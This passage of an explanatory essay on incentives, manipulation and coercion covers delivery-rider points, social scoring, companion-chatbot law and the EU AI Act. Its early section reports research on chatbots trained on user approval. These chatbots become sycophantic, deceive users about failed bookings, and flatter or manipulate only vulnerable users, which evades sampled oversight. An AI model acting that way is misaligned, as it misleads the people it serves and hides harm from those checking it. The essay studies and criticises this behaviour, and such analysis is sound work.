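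Anthropic's 9 percent can't be compared directly with the 49 points that Cheng and colleagues found, because Anthropic was judging its own product and looked for different signs, such as whether Claude held its position when challenged. Its figures suggest that flattery is most common where people feel most strongly and where answers are hard to check.

### How approval turns into flattery

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements. Raters compare two answers, or users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and training makes the chatbot give more of the kinds of answers people prefer. If people slightly prefer flattering answers, training makes the chatbot more flattering, even if nobody at the company wants that.

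If users slightly prefer flattery, repeated training can make it much more common. In a simplified example, one answer in ten flatters the user at first. Users approve of 77 percent of the flattering answers and 70 percent of the frank ones, and each round of training adjusts how common each kind is in proportion to its approval rate. The odds of a flattering answer then rise by 10 percent per round, so 55 percent of answers flatter after 25 rounds and 93 percent after 50. A preference of this size is plausible, since people in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9 percent higher.

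In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it flattered users excessively. In its second, more detailed explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Training on user feedback can also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from users simulated by another language model. The models learned, for example, to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, and to encourage people with a drug habit to continue. When only 2 percent of the simulated users approved of such answers, a model could learn to recognise those users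 and behave normally with everyone else.

To see why, suppose that 20 of 1,000 users can be won over by a harmful answer. Of these 20, 90 percent would like the harmful answer and 50 percent would like a good one. Of the other 980, 10 percent would like the harmful answer and 80 percent would like a good one. The table shows how many of the 1,000 would press thumbs-up for each answer.

| Who gets the harmful answer | Approval from the 20 | Approval from the other 980 | Total |
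|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 784 | 794 |
| Everybody | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Only the 20 | 18 | 784 | 802 |

A system that maximises approval chooses the last row, much as a system that personalises incentives sends threats to the couriers who respond to them. A company that checks a random sample of conversations would see a harmful answer in only one in 50 of them.

Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and using a second model to filter the training data. These measures helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler. Standard tests for sycophancy often failed to detect it. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what training on user feedback can produce, but not how often this has happened in products. The withdrawn ChatGPT update involved real users, but it flattered users in general rather than targeting a vulnerable few.

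In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues consider whether a system can manipulate people when nobody intended it to. They discuss four features of manipulation: an incentive to influence someone, intent, covertness and harm. Since software may have no intentions in the human sense, they suggest asking whether it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly.

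By this test, a model that flatters only the users who fall for it is a clear case, because it adjusts its behaviour to the person it influences. Flattering every user is a less clear case, because the model may have just learned to talk that way, but it is still covert, since users take the praise for an honest opinion. A reply that threatens to hold the user's arm is hardly covert, and this tactic drew the most objections in the farewell experiments.

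### Rules for companion chatbots

California and New York were among the first US states with laws on companion chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Under the Californian law, SB 243, operators must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. They must also tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the law in *Companion chatbots* (2026).

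If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the app must suggest a break at least every three hours and repeat that the chatbot is artificial. The operator must also take reasonable steps to keep sexual content from minors. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding users "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", according to analyses by the California Senate Judiciary Committee and the California Assembly. The clause also covered chatbots that encouraged people to use them more. The committee's summary of the law as passed includes neither requirement.

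The clause was aimed at an effect that the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner studied in the 1950s. Animals that receive food after an unpredictable number of pecks or presses keep pecking or pressing long after the food stops, because they are used to long waits. Slot machines also pay out after an unpredictable number of plays. In the app Linky, users can spend virtual coins on random draws of cards, some of them rare, and the clause would probably have covered these draws. It's harder to say whether it would have covered compliments, which also arrive after an unpredictable number of messages. The ban on encouraging more use seems a better fit for the message "Before you go, I want to say one more thing".

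Two other Californian proposals dealt with children. In 2025 the governor vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably do certain harmful things, such as encourage violence. SB 300, which the Senate committee considered in January 2026, proposed stricter duties to keep sexual content from minors. Industry groups opposed it, arguing that nobody had yet seen how the existing law worked.

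Karpas reports that most American bills on chatbots rely on telling users they are talking to a machine. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told her that nearly all users already know this, and that knowing it doesn't stop them from reacting socially. The experiments support the second point, since the label "AI" did not weaken the effect of flattery on people's judgement. A reminder every three hours also does nothing about a manipulative reply that keeps someone in the chat for a minute and a half.

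General consumer law can apply to some false promises of a reward. Chen and Hiniker mention Match Group, a dating company that used "someone likes you" notifications to draw people back or sell them subscriptions. A permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission now restricts deceptive advertising by the company and requires it to make cancellation simpler.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to 35 million euros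 or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A company can't defend itself by saying that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect alone is enough. The requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. When users said goodbye, the promise of one more thing kept them for an extra 82 seconds. If the effect never faded, that would add up to about eight hours over a year of daily goodbyes. A regulator would find it easier to act against a companion that isolates a user from their family or persuades them to spend their savings.

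Article 5 also bans AI systems that cause significant harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. That would cover a companion that significantly harms a child by exploiting their trust. It is less clear whether loneliness counts as a social situation, although lonely people are among the most likely to want an AI companion.

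## Which designs leave people free to choose?

A scheme that changes behaviour and is hard to game may still leave people with little choice. Autonomy is a person's ability to choose for reasons they understand and accept, with a real option to refuse. Philosophers have often approached autonomy by asking when one person coerces another.

### Threats, offers and baselines

The standard example of coercion is a robber who says, "Your money or your life." The robber removes the victim's option of keeping both, whereas an employer who offers a wage adds an option that the other person can turn down. Many philosophers have therefore assumed that threats coerce and offers don't, Kiener writes in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*. A threat is a proposal to make people worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. On this view, penalties are threats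 and rewards are offers.

Some threats are too weak to coerce. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) requires that the victim would much rather comply than suffer the consequence, which rules out "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together." He can't say exactly where the limit lies, and is unsure whether it is coercive to demand $199 by threatening to throw ink on a $200 blazer. A 10-yuan fine probably falls below the limit for a rider who earns 400 yuan a day, while losing the account would be above it for a rider with no other income.

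We need a baseline to call someone "worse off". Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay on coercion shaped the later debate, distinguished what normally happens from what morally ought to happen. The two usually agree, but they differ in his example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning, then promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so he counted it as a threat.

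In another of Nozick's examples, a drug supplier who usually charges an addict $20 a dose demands an unpleasant task as well. The addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the new demand is a threat, even if the supplier ought not to be selling drugs at all. Critics objected to using the recipient's preference to decide what counts as a threat.

In 1973, Harry Frankfurt proposed a rival test that compares a proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had done nothing. His reason was that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt made an exception for proposers who have someone in their power. A university handout on his theory, *Coercion* (2026), lists three conditions for having someone in your power: the person can't easily get the benefit elsewhere, needs it to avoid serious harm, and faces an unfair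 price for it. When all three hold, refusing to provide the benefit counts as a threat.

### A rider who loses points

Suppose a platform deducts points for late orders and suspends riders whose scores fall too low. Whether this is a threat depends on the baseline used to judge if it makes riders worse off.

| Baseline | Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick, what normally happens | The platform used to fine riders for every late order, and this rider is rarely late | Offer |
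| Nozick, what normally happens | The platform used to ignore lateness | Threat |
| Nozick, what ought to happen | The rider was careless, and the platform has no duty to keep sending orders | No threat |
| Nozick, what ought to happen | The kitchen was slow | Threat |
| Frankfurt, the platform does nothing | We imagine away only the points rule, so the rider keeps getting orders | Threat |
| Frankfurt, the platform does nothing | We imagine away the whole platform, so the rider gets no orders from it | Offer, unless the rider is in the platform's power |

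To apply Frankfurt's test, we therefore have to decide what to imagine removed. Zimmerman discusses the same problem for wages. If one employer in a competitive market disappears, the worker can earn the same wage elsewhere, but if every employer's offer disappears, we have to guess what the economy would look like without them. Removing one delivery app would likewise leave riders with its competitors, which also deduct points.

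Frankfurt's exception seems more useful here. A student who delivers meals on three apps is in nobody's power, but a rider who has supported a family from one app for years may be. If the platform also makes an unfair demand, such as expecting riders to run red lights to keep up, the same rule can coerce that rider but not the student.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a fair threat coerces. On what Kiener calls moralised views, "Do your job or I'll fire you" isn't coercive because the employer may legitimately demand this. On non-moralised views, a police officer who says "Drop the gun or I will shoot" does coerce, but justifiably. A fair but severe points rule would therefore not be coercive on a moralised view, but would be justified coercion on a non-moralised one.

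*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* criticises most theories of coercion for looking mainly at the victim. A man with a gun and a child with a toy pistol can make the same demand and both believe it will work, but only the man has the power to coerce anyone. For platforms, this suggests looking at what makes a suspension frightening, such as the company's market share and its control over riders' records.

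### When an offer restricts freedom

Zimmerman argues that offers can coerce too. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island, and the next day offers him a bad job that will save him from starving. The man is glad to accept, but he would much rather be on the mainland, where the jobs are better. Zimmerman says that if the owner of the island's other factory reached the man first and made the same offer, that owner would be exploiting his misfortune but not coercing him.

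On this account, an offer is coercive if people would strongly prefer another feasible situation and whoever makes the offer is preventing them from having it. A situation can be feasible even if it is expensive for the proposer, as freeing slaves is for their owner.

Keeta's priority scheme in Hong Kong comes close to meeting these conditions. The company cut riders' pay, then offered more orders to those who would accept a further cut. Riders preferred the old rates, and these were presumably feasible because Keeta had been paying them. It is less clear whether Keeta prevented riders from earning the old rates or merely stopped offering them. Zimmerman leaves a similar question open about investors who refuse to finance a worker-owned steel plant. If the investors are only withholding help, he would call the resulting wage offers exploitative at most.

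He thinks that someone who secretly buys up all the penicillin and sells it to a sick person at an outrageous price is coercing that person, but that someone who charges the same price because an accident destroyed all the other stock is only exploiting them. A platform that used subsidies to drive out its rivals and then cut riders' pay would resemble the hoarder.

Unlike Zimmerman, Joel Feinberg argued that an offer can be coercive even if the proposer did not create the problem. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that a poor woman's child needs to survive, on condition that she has sex with him. Feinberg calls this coercive because she has no acceptable alternative. Zimmerman's account would make it exploitation, which can be just as wrong. The distinction may still affect the remedy. A platform that trapped its riders should restore their ability to leave, while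 one that found them already desperate should offer them fair terms.

Frankfurt focused instead on how people regard their own desires. He described a man who prefers fame to obscurity but hates being moved by that desire. If the man can't resist an offer that will make him famous, the offer coerces him. Few people find an app's streak irresistible, but the idea helps to distinguish a user who is glad that the streak gets her to study from one with an equally strong habit who resents it every evening.

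People may welcome these offers, and banning them takes away an option. If the law forbids the island job and nobody sends a boat, the man starves. This is a good reason to improve the terms or the alternatives before banning an offer, but whoever made the offer may still have done something wrong.

### Incentives as a form of power

The political theorist Ruth Grant thinks that comparing incentives to trade makes them look too innocent, because it implies that all that matters is whether both sides agreed. In *Ethics and Incentives*, Grant (2006) treats incentives as one way that some people get others to do what they want. She judges them by their purpose, whether people accept them voluntarily, and their effect on the character of everyone involved. In an interview with the CFA Institute, she rejected the usual ranking of persuasion above bargaining and bargaining above coercion, because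 the state uses coercion to enforce just laws and fraud is a kind of persuasion.

Grant developed the argument in her book *Strings Attached*. According to a review from the Cato Institute, she counts a benefit as an incentive only if it goes beyond what people have earned and is meant to change what they choose. In one of her cases, medical researchers offered to place intellectually disabled children in a better facility if their parents agreed to have them infected with hepatitis for a study. Grant objects that the offer was designed to override the parents' wish to protect their children, an objection that would apply even if every parent had agreed freely.

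A rule in Meritown, the Chinese city with 389 scoring rules, also falls short of her standards. It requires civil servants to collect volunteering points to remain eligible for promotion. Its purpose is respectable, but people whose careers depend on volunteering aren't really volunteering, and they may learn to treat helping others as paperwork. A small heating discount for residents who volunteer leaves them much freer to choose.

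The Cato review, which is partly critical, notes that if a large payment can make consent involuntary, offering a poor person $1 million to join a medical study might be wrong while offering it to a millionaire might not. It also objects that failure alone doesn't make an incentive unethical, and that when paid pupils cheat, the fault lies with the cheating and not the payment. The Times Higher Education review of *Strings Attached* finds that Grant's respect for people as rational agents sounds Kantian, while her concern with purpose sounds consequentialist. Brennan, in *Some Praise for Strings Attached*, accepts that the book provides no formula but thinks it asks the right questions. The lack of a formula matters when the standards conflict, as when a purpose is worthwhile but people don't share it.

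### Hidden influence

Unlike someone who gives in to a robber, a person who is being manipulated may not know what is happening or why. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider the damage to autonomy a deeper harm than the money it can cost people. The cases in their longer paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), include software that nudges workers.

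On this account, a hidden reward can violate autonomy more than an open fine. Suppose one platform announces a 10-yuan fine for every late order. A rider can hurry, pay the fine or work elsewhere, and knows the consequences of each choice. Another platform secretly predicts when riders are about to stop for the night and sends them an unusually good order. A rider who planned to go home at nine takes it, earns an extra 15 yuan and is still working at ten. The rider may never know that the app timed the order to keep them at work.

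One way to check for this kind of influence is to imagine the app showing riders the reason for an order, such as "We sent you this because you were about to log off". If they would be annoyed and go home, the scheme depended on their not knowing, but if they would still welcome the order, the secrecy made little difference.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that researchers need to test whether manipulation reduces autonomy in practice. This is fair, since a rider who takes one well-timed order can still run his own life. But a designer who relies on secrecy has tried to keep riders from doing so, and we can object to the attempt before anyone has measured its effect.

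Manipulation doesn't always depend on secrecy, however. A chatbot that writes "Please don't leave, I need you!" is openly asking the user to stay, but it exploits the user's concern for others, so it counts as manipulation by the definition used here.

European law treats manipulation mainly as a question of harm. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban on manipulation doesn't cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The guidelines also allow companion apps whose human-like design increases engagement, provided the apps don't use other manipulative practices that are likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Anyone who shares Susser and colleagues' concern would also ask whether the smoker had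 agreed to the subliminal messages.

### The European ban on social scoring

The AI Act's separate ban on social scoring doesn't require significant harm. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the resulting score leads to "detrimental or unfavourable treatment" that is either in an unrelated area of life or out of proportion to the behaviour.

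The ban took effect at the same time as the ban on manipulation, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no regulator had yet announced any action under it.

One of the European Commission's examples is much like Meritown. A municipality scores residents' trustworthiness, marking them down for volunteering too little, returning library books late or leaving rubbish out on the wrong day, and withdraws benefits from those with low scores. The ban applies only if an AI system plays an important enough part in producing the score, so it would not cover many of China's blacklists, which officials compile by hand. In principle, it also excludes scores for companies, and customers' ratings of a driver unless an AI system combines them with other data to evaluate the driver.

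The ban's wording mentions only bad treatment, which suggests that a government may reward people for behaviour it can't punish. But in its guidelines, the Commission interprets "unfavourable" as less favourable than the treatment of others, even if nobody suffers any particular harm. It adds that the ban may also cover awards and preferential treatment, such as priority for housing, because they put other people at a disadvantage. The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say.

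A housing example shows why the Commission's addition is needed. Suppose 400 people apply for 100 flats, each with a one-in-four chance. The city then reserves 80 flats for the 100 applicants with the highest scores. That leaves 20 flats for the other 300, whose chance falls to one in fifteen. The city can call this a reward, but it has cut most applicants' chance by almost three quarters.

Suzhou's points scheme for delivery riders raises the same problem, because one of its benefits is preferential treatment in housing. If a European city used AI to run a similar scheme, its legality could depend on whether a court accepted the Commission's reading.

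The Commission allows an online shop to use AI to give faster refunds to customers who return few goods, partly because everyone else can still use the standard process. An insurer may also charge more when a device in the car records dangerous driving, if the increase is proportionate to the risk.

Treating rewards more leniently than penalties is justified as long as people who decline the rewards keep what they had. It is not justified when the reward comes out of a fixed supply, as with the flats, or when the designer first makes the ordinary terms worse. An insurer that raises everyone's premium from 500 to 600 euros and then offers 100 euros off to drivers who accept tracking is in effect charging for privacy. A regulator should therefore check what happens to people who don't get the reward.

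### Five tests

These arguments suggest five tests for a scheme.

1. Known rule: people can find out what the scheme measures and what follows from it. Otherwise they can't decide how to respond, and the designer can exploit them unnoticed.
2. Real exit: people can refuse or leave without losing something they need, and the designer hasn't blocked their alternatives.
3. Contestable error: someone with the power to correct a wrong record will look at it in time. If people can lose points however they behave, their choices no longer decide the outcome.
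4. Proportionate stake: the consequence fits the behaviour and doesn't spill over into unrelated parts of life.
5. Shared goal: people want what the scheme is trying to achieve, or would want it if they thought it over.

The table applies them to five designs.

| Design | Known rule | Real exit | Contestable error | Proportionate stake | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit to stop smoking | Yes | Yes, most people declined | Probably, a second test can check the first | Yes, $150 that the smoker agreed to risk | Yes |
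| Riders' points | Partly, the effect on future orders is unclear | Easy for casual riders, hard for full-time ones | Partly, riders can report slow kitchens | Usually, but frequent lateness can cost a day's work | Partly, riders also want to be safe |
| Court blacklist | Mostly, entries cite the law, but many people fear being listed unknowingly | No, except by paying | Partly, the authority reviews its own decision | Often not, one debtor faced a travel ban over 593.55 yuan | Often not |
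| App streak | Yes | Yes, but the user loses the streak | Partly, some apps allow repairs | Usually, though a long streak can feel costly | Usually, at least at first |
| Companion's manipulative farewell | No | The user can close the app, but the message is there to delay this | No | Small each time, possibly large for a lonely user | No, the user wants to leave |

A scheme that passes four tests isn't necessarily better than one that passes three. The farewell takes little of most users' time, so it does well on the test of how much is at stake. But it fails the tests of a known rule and a shared goal because it works against a decision the user has just made.

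The tests also conflict. A smoker who withdrew the $150 deposit during a difficult week would lose the motivation it provided, so allowing a real exit at every moment would defeat a goal the smoker shares. It seems reasonable to require a free choice at the start and to limit how much people can lose and how long they are committed. Frankfurt's idea supports this, since the smoker wants the fear of losing $150 to influence them.

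When the blacklist is for unpaid debts, the creditor also has a claim. If debtors could leave the list without paying, many would have no reason to pay, and the court can't wait until they share its goal. The design then has to be judged more on the other three tests. Proportion is still difficult, because the same bans are harshest, relative to the debt, for the people who owe least. Matching the bans to the debt would help, but wrongly deciding that a large debtor could pay would then do more harm, so appeals would matter more.

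A known rule is easier to game, and correcting errors requires records that a platform can also use against riders. A delivery rider can prove that a kitchen was slow because the app recorded when he arrived and how long he waited. More detailed records would settle more disputes in riders' favour, but they would also help the platform work out the lowest pay each rider will accept. A platform could use such records only for appeals, though riders would need an outside inspector to confirm that it did.

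Many smokers want to quit and might be grateful for help from the chatbot that uses subliminal messages. But its method conflicts with a known rule, and smokers can't judge an influence they don't notice. The designer could describe the method beforehand and let them agree to it, much as smokers in the deposit trial agreed to risk their own money.
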